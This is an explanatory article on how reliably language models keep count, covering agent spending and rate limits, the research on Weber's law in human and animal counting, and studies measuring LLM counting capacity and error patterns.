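# Can language models keep count? How reliably neural networks track the quantities that oversight depends on

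## Why does oversight depend on counts, and where can a count be kept?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The agent calls a program such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and decides on the next call, until the task is done or something stops it, often a numerical limit. For example, an agent that collects market prices for a purchasing department might be allowed to spend 50 dollars on paid databases and make five calls a minute to them, and its operators might suspend it after three violations of a rule against sending customers' details outside the company. Each of these limits needs a tally, a running count or sum of events, and the tallies differ in kind more than one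 would guess from the wording of the limits.

### Four kinds of quantity

The 50-dollar limit needs a running sum of prices, because calls can differ in price and a count of them does not show how much the agent has spent. Some prices are also unknown until a call ends. A call to a language model is priced by the token (a word or a piece of a word), counting both input and output, and the length of the reply is unknown until it is finished. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) handles this by setting aside the most that the next reply could cost. In its invented example, a support ticket has a budget of 2 cents. The first reply costs 1 cent and the second could cost up to 1.46 cents, so the program stops, even though a second 1-cent reply would just have fitted.

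A plain count of events is simpler, because every event adds exactly one. This is enough for an operator who wants to cap the agent at 500 calls in total. But someone still has to decide what to count, including whether to include calls that fail or calls that the software repeats automatically after a lost connection.

A limit of five calls a minute applies to a moving window, the last sixty seconds, so the count falls whenever a call becomes a minute old. If the count instead reset at the start of each clock minute, the agent could make five calls at 10:00:58 and five more at 10:01:01, or ten calls in three seconds. To enforce the moving limit, a program stores the times of the last five calls and permits a new one only when the oldest is at least sixty seconds old. Keeping this count therefore requires a clock and a record of call times, not just a single number. Rolling windows also govern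 access to AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its enterprise customers a pool of usage that resets on a rolling window.

To apply the rule about three violations, someone must recognise each violation before counting it. Purchases have prices and calls are logged, but logs don't show which actions broke a rule. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that types a customer's surname into an outside search engine has sent customer details out of the company, or whether a message with two names in it counts as one violation or two. Operators often leave such judgements to a monitor, a second system that reads the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. The monitor may itself be a language model.

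Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a threshold rule in use, meaning a rule that triggers an action when a tally reaches a set number. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking a human to approve actions. The tally of consecutive blocks resets to zero whenever a call passes, while the session tally only grows. Because both are tallies of blocks, they leave out harmful commands that the classifier lets through and include harmless ones that it blocks.

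A 2026 incident suggests how differently these limits affect the same behaviour. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report on AI risk by the security company Mandiant. The details here come second-hand from a company blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026). A financial firm had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. With no attacker involved, the agent met a corrupted empty value, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

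These figures come to roughly 3.30 dollars a call and at least four calls a second. A 50-dollar cap would have stopped the agent after about fifteen calls, within the first few seconds. A limit of five calls a minute would have allowed up to 300 calls in the hour, costing about 1,000 dollars, because a rate limit slows spending but does not cap it. A rule about violations might never have fired, because the agent had permission to use the databases and was trying to do its job. Avilla writes in *Budgets* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's spending caps, that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost".

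### What a language model has to count with

Software can track any of the first three quantities in a few lines of code. A language model is built quite differently, and a few terms are enough to describe how.

The model works only on the tokens in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The model can no longer use text that has dropped out of the window unless a program puts it back.

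Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and at each layer it holds what the network has computed so far at that position in the text. Within a layer, attention carries information from one token to another. To update the list at one position, the network compares that position with earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted average of what they hold. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. This design has no counter in the programmer's sense, a memory cell that goes up by one each time something happens, so the network would have to produce any count through these weights and averages.

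Researchers look for such a count with a linear probe. They take the numbers h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on from the residual stream, and fit a formula of the simplest kind,

estimate = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + … + b,

on texts for which they know the true count. Then they try the formula on texts that it has not met. If the estimates come out right, the count is present in the network in a form that a weighted sum can extract. That leaves open whether the model makes any use of it. The readout, the step that turns an internal quantity into the words or digits of an answer, can go wrong even when the quantity itself is in good order.

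Finally, many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before they answer. The tokens of this text enter the context window like any others, so the model can refer back to them. This matters for counting because once the model has written down a number, it doesn't have to work it out again from all the earlier text.

### Three places for a tally

A silent count exists only in the network's internal activations and is never written down. The purest test of it is to give the model a row of identical items and ask for the total. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that in such a row "every item adds to the total and no item records it". Few people would choose to rely on a silent count, but they do when they put a limit into an agent's instructions ("spend no more than 50 dollars") and give it nothing to count with, or when a reviewer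 pastes a day's log into a model and asks for the number of violations with no working shown.

A written count is one that the model spells out step by step, in its reasoning or in notes that it keeps in a file. Anthropic's article on context engineering gives an example from an experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon. The agent's notes recorded that it had been training in one area for the last 1,234 steps and that one of its creatures had gained eight levels towards a target of ten. Anthropic calls such tallies precise, though the article does not compare them with the game's own record. To update a written count, the agent only has to read the last number and add to it, but it has to do so every time, and the note has to be kept.

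A count kept in the context window can be lost during a long task. When a conversation nearly fills the window, software commonly replaces the older text with a summary that the model writes, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards redundant tool outputs. This is sensible for programming, but it may remove the individual events behind a tally. Nobody can then recount them from the window, and the total remains only if the summary includes it.

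An external counter is ordinary software outside the model. Its natural users are those who pay for an agent or are responsible for it, such as platforms, employers and payment services. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a counter that keeps a running total in dollars. The platform prices the session's tokens at public list rates, adds 10 dollars per 1,000 web searches and 8 cents per hour of running time, and compares the total with the cap before each new request to the model. A request already under way still finishes, so the total can end slightly above the cap. Amazon's cloud business has a similar control for agents that make purchases. Its AgentCore service checks each payment against a maximum and rejects any that would exceed it, regardless of the agent's own judgement, according to the Canadian fintech association NCFA.

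Mixed arrangements are common and can hide where a weakness is. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier judges one call at a time, and totalling the results doesn't require a model. A monitor that reads a finished transcript and reports "four violations" has to both recognise the violations and count them, and if the total is wrong, we can't tell from it which step failed.

### Exact numbers and rough ones

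How accurate a tally must be depends on how it is used. Suspending an agent after its third violation requires an exact count, because an error of one means suspending it too early or allowing an extra violation. Pacing spending requires much less precision. If a purchasing agent has spent about 12 dollars of its 50 and the next query costs 10 cents, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 11 or 13. But if it has spent 49.95 dollars, the same query would put it over the limit, so the tally has to be exact. Even for a single limit, then, a rough tally can be enough until the total gets close to the limit.

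Anthropic offers a separate product for each need. The dollar cap just described is meant to be exact. Customers see the figure in whole cents, but the software enforces the cap on the unrounded sum. The other product, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, is an allowance of tokens for a whole task. Software does the counting here too, but it shows the model a running countdown so that the model can set priorities and finish in good order. The documentation calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". In its worked example, an agent that starts with 100,000 tokens has about 81,000 left when it delivers its report. The agent would hardly have needed to do anything differently if the countdown had read 75,000. A badly wrong figure can change what the agent does, even though nothing is enforced. Anthropic warns that a model whose budget looks clearly too small for the task may decline it or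 stop early with a partial result.

### A limit that software enforces

A research benchmark is a good example of a hard limit in use, because its organisers have to treat every contestant alike. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models the same 24 invented tasks, such as booking a train journey, matching invoices or repairing a small program. Each attempt could use at most 48 requests to the model, 64 tool calls and 98,304 tokens of output, including reasoning. A proxy, which is a program that passes messages between the agent's software and the model, counted every request and its output tokens, and refused any request that would exceed a limit. A second program, the tool guard, counted the tool calls.

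The models play no part in this. The forty-ninth request would fail whether a model estimated that it had made ten requests or ninety. The organisers did have to decide what counts as an event. Only tool calls that reach the simulated environment count towards the 64. Calls that the agent's software rejects beforehand, for instance because they name a nonexistent tool, go into a separate log. Zhu and colleagues also switched off automatic retries, so that one failed request would not become several.

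This works because every request passes through one point, where a program can count it without understanding it. Violations of a rule about customers' details do not all pass through such a point in recognisable form. Money may leave through several accounts, only some of which have a meter. And an agent that has to plan its spending needs some sense of the total before the refusal comes. In all of these cases at least part of the work falls to a language model, and the model will sometimes get the number wrong without any intention to evade the limit. (Deliberate evasion is a different problem, and better arithmetic would not solve it.)

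How a model's counting errors vary with the size of the count affects which safeguards can rely on it. The errors might grow in proportion to the quantity, as they do in people's and animals' estimates under Weber's law. They might stay about the same size however large the count becomes, or the count might be exact up to some length and then break down. If the typical error is 5 per cent, a tally of three violations is almost always right, while a tally of 1,000 calls is typically off by about fifty. If the typical error is about two at any size, the tally is too unreliable to enforce a three-violation rule, but a tally of 1,000 is accurate enough for practical purposes. A model that counts perfectly up to some length would pass every shorter test, then fail in the long unattended run for which the operators had set the limit.

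## What would Weber-like counting look like in data?

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is a fixed fraction of their magnitude. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 will need a difference of about 20 grams at 200. This relationship is called Weber's law, and the fraction is the Weber fraction, written w. Weber studied sensations, but later psychologists found the same law in people's sense of number, as Dehaene recounts in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003). A Weber fraction of 0.15 means that a person needs a difference of about 15 per cent, such as 115 dots against 100.

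Psychologists measure this in two ways. In a discrimination test, people say which of two sets is larger. In an estimation test, they see one set and name a number, and the experimenter measures how much the answers vary for sets of the same size. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation (SD) of the answers divided by their mean. If the noise grows in proportion to the quantity, this coefficient is the same at every size, a pattern called scalar variability.

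The two tests are connected. Suppose a person's internal estimate of n items has an SD of w times n, with w = 0.15. They will pick the larger of 100 and 115 about 74 per cent of the time. They will do equally well with 20 and 23, because only the ratio matters.

Very small sets seem to be an exception. Adults who see between one and four dots name the number quickly and almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing. In an experiment that Testolin and McClelland (2020) re-examined in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, answers were slower and much less accurate from five dots upwards. When people have no time to count a larger set, they rely on the approximate number system, a rough sense of quantity that needs no words and that humans share with many animals. In *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, adults saw between 8 and 32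 coins for half a second, and their estimates had an average coefficient of variation of 0.179. An earlier study with dots had found 0.217, so a w of 0.15 would be rather good for a person.

### Counting without words

An agent makes tool calls one after another, so counting them is more like experiments on sequences, many of which used animals, than experiments with dots. In 1971 the psychologists Platt and Johnson trained rats to press a lever 4, 8, 16 or 24 times before going for food, with a penalty for going too early. The rats most often stopped at the required number or slightly above it, and their stopping points varied more as the number rose, according to Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes in *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers*. *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice* reports similar results from later experiments with pigeons that had to peck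 4 to 32 times and mice with targets of 10, 20 and 40.

*A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes* (Meck and Church, 1983) discusses a 1962 study in which thirstier rats pressed faster but still stopped after about the same number of presses. This suggests that the rats were counting and not just timing themselves, which would be hard to tell apart if they had always pressed at the same pace.

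Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, gave adults a version of the rats' task. An odd number from 7 to 25 appeared on a screen, and the participant pressed a key as fast as possible, without counting, until the number of presses felt right. In a second task, a dot flashed at irregular intervals, and the participant said roughly how many flashes there had been. The rate was eight flashes a second, about twice as fast as people can count in words. In both tasks, the mean and SD of the responses rose in proportion to the true number, so the coefficient of variation was constant. Whalen and colleagues also asked people to reproduce intervals of time. These attempts were much more variable than the key presses, so people were unlikely to be judging the number of presses by how long they had been pressing.

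Pressing fast makes silent counting difficult but does not rule it out. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting* (2001), therefore had eight adults say "the" aloud with every press, which makes it hard to think of a number word at the same time. They pressed more than five times a second. In two comparison conditions, six of the eight counted their presses aloud, either pronouncing every number in full or repeating one to ten while keeping track of the tens in their heads. Targets ranged from 2 to 32, with twenty attempts at each. When people said "the", their totals varied widely and the coefficient of variation hardly changed with the target. When they counted aloud, their totals varied much less, and the coefficient fell as the target rose.

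Cordes and colleagues also looked for a break at four or five, where subitizing is thought to end, and found none. Small targets had the same proportional scatter as large ones. People report small groups of dots almost perfectly, but the dots are all visible at once, whereas key presses have to be added up as they happen. Violations in an agent's log also have to be added up one by one, so subitizing may not help in applying a three-violation rule. If a silent counter had scalar noise with w = 0.15 at such small numbers, it would report three violations correctly only about 73 per cent of the time.

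The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon described their language as having words for one, two and many. He reported that Pirahã adults did very poorly on matching tasks with more than three objects, and that their errors had a constant coefficient of variation. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that even the word Gordon had taken for "one" did not mean exactly one. When they repeated his matching tasks, Pirahã adults could match a large row of objects exactly while the row was in front of them, but became inaccurate when they had to remember it. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities over time. On this view, the Pirahã understand what an exact match is and lack only a way to remember the quantity.

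When English speakers cannot use their number words, they behave much like people who have none. Frank (2012) points out that adults who see sets too briefly to count make the same systematic errors as infants and pigeons, and that people without number words make these errors even when the sets appear more slowly.

The evidence for Weber's law in counting is more mixed than these results suggest. Testolin and McClelland reanalysed the 1971 rat experiment, which reviewers had presented as a textbook example of scalar variability. They measured the response curves in the published figure and fitted the standard deviation as a power of the mean. A power of 1 would indicate scalar variability, but the best fits for the two rats were 0.48 and 0.55, close to a square-root law. In two studies of people looking at dots, they again found that variability grew more slowly than Weber's law predicts.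 They accept that some experiments, including that of Whalen and colleagues, show scalar variability, and conclude that the pattern depends on the task.

A much larger experiment found the opposite. In *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015) had seven rats watch lights flash on their left and right, up to 15 times on each side, and rewarded them for choosing the side with more flashes. Over 525,073 trials, the estimated SD of the rats' internal counts grew linearly with the number of flashes. This linear model fitted better than one in which the SD grew with the square root of that number, and better than one in which the first three or four flashes were free of noise. The rats chose sides rather than reporting numbers, so these SDs depend on the statistical model the researchers fitted to the choices. Still, the number of trials makes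 this better evidence than curves read off a figure for two rats.

### Where proportional noise could come from

Meck and Church proposed that rats count with the same mechanism they use for timing. An internal pacemaker sends out pulses, and a switch controls whether the pulses reach an accumulator, which keeps the total. To time a sound, the animal lets the pulses through for as long as the sound lasts. To count, it lets them through for a fixed period at each event, equivalent to about 200 milliseconds, so every event adds about the same amount. The animal then compares the total with the totals it remembers from earlier rewarded trials.

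To test this, Meck and Church taught ten rats to press one lever after two bursts of noise spread over 2 seconds, and another lever after eight bursts spread over 8 seconds. They then varied the number of bursts while holding the duration at 4 seconds, and varied the duration while holding the number at four. The rats were about equally sensitive to both, with a Weber fraction of 0.24 for number and 0.22 for duration. Methamphetamine shifted both judgements by about 10 per cent in the same direction, as expected if the drug sped up a shared pacemaker.

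An accumulator produces scalar noise if all the cups in a trial share the same proportional error, but not if each cup varies independently. If the pacemaker's speed varies from trial to trial with an SD of 15 per cent, every cup in a given trial is too large or too small by the same proportion, and so is the total. The SD of the total is then 0.15 times n, or 15 at n = 100. If each cup instead varies independently with an SD of 15 per cent, large and small cups partly cancel, and the SD of the total is 0.15 times the square root of n, or 1.5 at n = 100.

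Meck and Church assumed that the noise comes from a pacemaker whose speed varies between trials. Gallistel and colleagues locate it in memory: the count may accumulate accurately, but reading it back gives a value that is off by some fraction. Scott and colleagues compared eight models, and the best one also added noise to the final total rather than at each flash, though they call this result tentative. In an artificial network, errors could likewise enter with each item or only at the readout.

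Another explanation is that the internal scale is compressed. Gustav Fechner, who built on Weber's work, suggested that sensations lie on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere. On such a scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, so the two pairs are equally easy to tell apart. (One proposed reason for compression is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited precision should use most of it for the most common values.) The main alternative is a linear scale, on which 100 and 110 are as far apart as 10 and 20, but with noise that grows with the number.

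These two accounts predict almost the same answers. On the logarithmic scale, the internal value for n items is ln n + e, where e is a random error with an SD of, say, 0.15. To name a number, the person has to undo the logarithm, which gives

answer = n × exp(e) ≈ n × (1 + e).

The SD of the answers is therefore about 0.15 times n, the same as for a linear scale with w = 0.15. At n = 100, an error of one SD in either direction gives 116 or 86 on the logarithmic scale and 115 or 85 on the linear one. Answers from the logarithmic scale should have a slightly longer tail of high values. But people may also stretch or compress the numbers when they turn an inner magnitude into a word, and an experimenter who sees only the word can't separate the two effects. Dehaene wrote in 2003 that it was hard to see how behaviour alone could ever decide between the two scales, with one possible exception.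 *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping* (Dotan and Dehaene, 2016) still described the two models as equally accurate for behavioural data.

Gallistel and colleagues disagree, arguing that on a logarithmic scale the difference between 60 and 30 should feel the same as the difference between 6 and 3. In one experiment, pigeons chose between a fixed number of flashes and the number still left from a larger total, which requires something like subtraction. The point where the birds switched depended on the actual difference, as it would on a linear scale. Dehaene replied that the two models make essentially equivalent predictions.

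Dehaene finds the better evidence in the brain. The neuroscientists Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller recorded monkey neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. The response curves were symmetrical and equally wide when plotted on a logarithmic scale, but lopsided and unequal in width on a linear one. However, the experiment used only one to five dots, and a power function fitted almost as well as the logarithm. Researchers can examine artificial networks much more fully because they can record every activation.

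All of these accounts treat a number as a magnitude, like the level in the jug, so a small disturbance gives a nearby number. In a system that stores numbers as symbols, a small error can give a distant one. In binary code fifteen is 01111 and sixteen is 10000, and Gallistel and colleagues note that one wrong digit can turn fifteen into seven but cannot turn it into sixteen. Similarly, an agent that miscopies one digit of a written count might turn 1,234 calls into 1,934.

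### Four error profiles

The experiments suggest several patterns to look for in a counter whose workings are unknown. Suppose it has to report the number of items in a list as a whole number, and a tester gives it many lists of 10 items and many of 100.

With scalar noise, the SD is w times n. If w = 0.15, the SD is 1.5 at n = 10 and 15 at n = 100. An answer is exactly right after rounding if the error is smaller than one half. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 26 per cent of the time at n = 10, where one half is a third of an SD, and about 3 per cent of the time at n = 100, where one half is a thirtieth of an SD.

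A person who counts aloud makes separate slips, skipping an item here and counting one twice there. Suppose that the counter adds an extra one at 5 per cent of items and misses another 5 per cent, each time independently. The error at each item is +1, −1 or 0, with an average of zero and a variance of

0.05 × 1² + 0.05 × (−1)² = 0.1.

The variances of independent errors add up, so after n items the variance is 0.1n and the SD is the square root of 0.1n, which is 1.0 at n = 10 and 3.2 at n = 100. The counter is exactly right about 45 per cent of the time at n = 10 and 13 per cent at n = 100. As a share of the total, the SD falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Cordes and colleagues expected this pattern and found it when people counted aloud.

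A counter might also be perfect up to some capacity and then break down. Suppose it counts lists of up to 50 items correctly and, for any longer list, picks a number between 51 and 150 at random. All of its answers are right at n = 10. At n = 100, the SD is about 29 and 1 per cent of the answers are right. Real systems could behave quite differently beyond their capacity. For example, a system that answered "50" for every longer list would have an SD of zero on those lists and always be wrong.

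Finally, a counter may give certain numbers too often. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024) reports this in two early models that answer questions about pictures, ViLT and BLIP-2. Given images of up to ten objects, both models tended to repeat answers such as 4 and 6, probably because certain layouts were common in their training data. A test can miss this problem. A counter that always reported whichever of 10, 20, 50 and 100 was nearest would get a perfect score if the test used only those round numbers. At n = 75 it would never be right, and if it answered 50 half the time and 100 the other half, its SD would be 25.

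| Profile in the worked example | SD at n = 10 | SD at n = 100 | Exact at n = 10 | Exact at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar noise, w = 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 | 26% | 3% |
| Independent slips, 5% added and 5% missed | 1.0 | 3.2 | 45% | 13% |
| Capacity of 50, then random guesses | 0 | 29 | 100% | 1% |
| Nearest of 10, 20, 50 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

### The slope test

In three of the four rows, the counter is right much less often at 100 items than at 10, but only one of those three follows Weber's law. So a graph showing that accuracy falls with length is not evidence for the law, even if the curve is smooth.

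A graph of the average error can mislead too. Suppose a counter misses 5 per cent of items and never counts one twice. Its average answer is 95 for 100 items and 950 for 1,000, so the average shortfall grows in proportion to the count. But the scatter around that average grows only with the square root of the count, from about 2.2 to 6.9. The tester has to measure the scatter around the counter's mean answer and treat the bias separately.

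To see how the scatter grows, write it as a power of the count, SD = c × nᵇ, and take logarithms:

log SD = log c + b × log n.

On a plot of log SD against log n, the points should lie on a straight line with slope b. A slope of 1 means scalar noise, in which case c is the Weber fraction. A slope of one half means independent slips, and a slope of zero means the scatter doesn't change with list length. In the worked examples, log n (in base ten) rises by 1 between 10 and 100 items, while log SD rises by 1 for the scalar counter and by 0.5 for the counter that makes independent slips.

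Cordes and colleagues ran an equivalent test on the coefficient of variation instead of the SD, which lowers every slope by one. They expected a slope of zero for scalar noise and −0.5 for slips. The average slope was −0.06 when people said "the", −0.51 when they counted in full and −0.69 when they counted in tens. The equivalent slopes for the SD are 0.94, 0.49 and 0.31. The samples were small. Only five people provided usable data for full counting, and the difference between their average slope and zero fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

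The test needs many answers at widely spaced sizes. Twenty answers estimate an SD only to within about 16 per cent. Between 7 and 25 items, the range that Whalen and colleagues used, the SD grows by a factor of 3.6 under scalar noise and 1.9 under slips, which is not a large difference given that uncertainty. Between 10 and 1,000 items, the factors are 100 and 10.

Small counts can also mislead if the counter has some constant noise as well as proportional noise. Scott and colleagues found that a constant plus a proportional term described their rats best. If the SD is 0.5 + 0.15n, for example, it is 0.65 at one item, 2.0 at ten and 15.5 at a hundred, so the log-log slope is 0.49 from one to ten items and 0.89 from ten to a hundred. Someone who tested only up to ten items would conclude that the counter makes independent slips, when most of its noise at larger counts is proportional.

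Pooling can create the opposite mistake. If one wording of a question makes a model answer 10 per cent too low and another makes it answer 10 per cent too high, the spread of the combined answers is proportional to n. The slope is then 1 even if the model always gives the same answer when the wording and n are the same.

The range of possible answers also affects how much estimates vary. In one of the dot studies that Testolin and McClelland reanalysed, people saw between 10 and 80 dots and could answer only in tens, up to 80. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.28 at 30 dots to 0.11 at 80, partly because nobody could overestimate 80. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* shows that even without such a ceiling, people's estimates become noisier when they expect a wider range of numbers.

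Sizes at which every answer was the same have zero spread, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they drop out of the calculation. Cordes and colleagues and Testolin and colleagues excluded such cases. For a counter with a capacity, this removes the most informative data, the sizes at which it made no mistakes. It is better to plot the points before fitting a line, because a sudden jump suggests a capacity, and a zigzag with low points at round numbers suggests favoured answers. In many of the cases Testolin and colleagues examined, no straight line fitted.

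A tester can also check Weber's law directly with pairs of numbers in the same ratio. A counter with scalar noise and w = 0.15 picks the larger of 2 and 3 about 97 per cent of the time, and the larger of 20 and 30 just as often. The counter that makes independent slips is right about 90 per cent of the time with 2 and 3 and almost always right with 20 and 30.

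## Do language models' counting errors grow in proportion to the count?

No published study appears to have run the slope test on items in text, so nobody has shown that a language model's counts have a constant coefficient of variation. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested for a constant coefficient in three models' internal responses to written numbers, rather than in their counts, and found that the noise shrank as the numbers rose. Studies of counting record how often a model is exactly right, how far off it is on average, or which wrong numbers it gives. Some of these weaker measurements can still distinguish the four error profiles.

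### How far models count before they fail

The largest study is *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which first appeared as *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026). Dai and Fan gave each model a row of identical letters separated by commas ("a, a, a") and asked how many there were. The models were told to answer with only a single integer, and they had no tools. In each scan, the row started at one letter and grew by one letter per question. Only exact answers counted as correct.

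The scan produces a sequence of right and wrong answers. To find the counting capacity, Dai and Fan look for the best place to cut this sequence in two, with the model right more than half the time before the cut and less than half the time after it. Suppose there are n answers, the cut comes after the first k, and c₁ answers before it and c₂ answers after it are exact. The shares of exact answers are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the score of the cut is

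c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

A cut's score is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, given the shares of correct answers before and after the cut. The capacity is the length at the best-scoring cut. That cut is accepted only if its score exceeds the score for a single share across the whole sequence by more than ln n, where n is the number of lengths tested. For example, if a model gets 48 of the first 50 lengths right and 4 of the next 50, a cut at 50 scores −22.3, while a single share of 52 per cent scores −69.2. The gain of 47 is far above ln 100, or 4.6.

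In 284 of the 296 scans, the model was right again at some length beyond its first wrong answer, so the first mistake was usually an isolated slip. The capacity is therefore not the length at which that mistake occurred.

The 296 scans covered 205 models, many tested both with and without reasoning. Some reasoning models used up their output allowance before reaching a clear limit, so their scans give only a lower bound on capacity. Every other model lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the Sol version of GPT-5.6 reached about 95.

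A capacity alone doesn't rule out Weber's law, because a counter with scalar noise is also usually wrong beyond some length. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, that length is only four. To reach 50, the counter would need a Weber fraction of about 0.015, a tenth of a person's. The fitting method would also find a boundary even if accuracy declined smoothly, so the profiles have to be distinguished by how quickly accuracy falls.

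Dai and Fan measured this by scanning ten models five more times around their boundaries and pooling the answers. Claude Fable 5, whose boundary in these scans was typically at 330 items, was right at least 80 per cent of the time up to 313 items. By 345 items it was right no more than 20 per cent of the time. The two smooth profiles predict a far slower decline for a counter that is right half the time at 330:

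| Counter | 80% exact at | 20% exact at |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar noise | about 175 items | about 880 items |
| Independent slips | about 90 items | about 1,600 items |
| Claude Fable 5, measured | 313 items | 345 items |

Under scalar noise, the share of exact answers drops from 80 to 20 per cent when the standard deviation grows about fivefold, from 0.39 to 1.97. Because the standard deviation is proportional to the count, the count has to grow about fivefold too. With independent slips, the count has to grow even more, because the standard deviation grows more slowly than the count.

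The width of the drop in accuracy was measurable in nine of the ten models, with a median of about a tenth of the model's capacity. The drop was most gradual in GPT-5.6 Sol, where accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent between 93 and 134 items. That is a 1.4-fold increase in the count, whereas scalar noise would produce the same drop over a fivefold increase. This is strong evidence that the models have a capacity beyond which their counting breaks down, and that neither scalar noise nor independent slips are the main source of error in this task.

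The boundary moves somewhat from scan to scan. In nine of the ten models, the five repeats had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6 per cent of the capacity. Scans that started from short lengths varied more, and five of them put the boundary of Gemini 3.7 Flash at values from 290 to 394. Dai and Fan warn that a single scan can differ from the others by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences between models mean little.

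Each scan includes only one question per length, so it gives no standard deviation at any length. The raw answers are public, and someone could estimate one by pooling answers from neighbouring lengths.

### Errors of exactly one hundred

Real models' wrong answers follow patterns, unlike those of the counter in the worked example of a capacity, which guessed at random once it had lost count. Dai and Fan found that some wrong answers rise with the true count and stay a fixed distance from it. Most of these are off by one to five, but beyond about a hundred items some also cluster near 100 too high, 100 too low and 50 too low. Other wrong answers are the same round number whatever the true count is.

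Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest example of errors of a fixed size. Of its 47 errors past the boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Noise on an internal magnitude would produce answers like 290 or 305 for 297 items, not repeated answers of 197.

Gemini 3.7 Flash might have had the right total and dropped a hundred while writing the digits. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words, and then as four separate digits. The answer was exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors with words, and in 42 of 58 with separate digits. When they asked for only the last digit of the count, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. It had lost the hundreds and kept the units, as when one digit of a symbolic code is damaged and the others stay intact. However, the model writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it could have lost the hundred there.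 Gemma 4 26B, which answers immediately, makes a smaller error of the same kind, and its most common wrong answer is ten too low.

These mistakes are regular enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned a reseller that advertised several Claude, GPT and Grok models. All the supposed Claude models they scanned had capacities between 460 and 480 and were off by one at 365, 470, 480 and 490 items, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The supposed GPT and Grok models matched one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that each of the two groups ran on a single model.

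### The effect of the symbol

A general-purpose counter would count any symbol equally well, but how high three of the four models could count depended on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters and only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Switching from commas to section signs lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit from 370 to 42, and replacing the letter a with α lowered it to 96. Llama 4 Maverick counted single a's to 55 and pairs ("aa") to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit was nearly the same with commas (351) and section signs (349).

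Dai and Fan tested eleven such encodings on 16 models. Differences between the models explained 77 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the encoding explained 6 per cent on average. The remaining 18 per cent came from scan noise and from effects specific to one model, like those above. Models that counted far with one symbol generally counted far with the others. These proportions depend on which models are compared, however. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, model and encoding mattered about equally.

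The number of tokens per item explained only about 1 per cent of the variation within a model, so an operator can't work out a model's capacity for one kind of record from its capacity for another by comparing the records' lengths in tokens.

### Counting with and without instructions to count

*Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) uses tasks taken from psychology. In the naming task, the model reads a string such as "table table table" and reports the number of words. In the production task, it receives a number and writes a letter or word that many times. The targets were the multiples of 10 from 10 to 100. The five main models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family.

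There were four sets of instructions. The first told the model to count carefully and keep track by writing numbers or marks. The second didn't say how to proceed. The third allowed counting "in your mind" but no visible marks. The fourth forbade counting altogether, as in the experiments where people say "the" with every key press.

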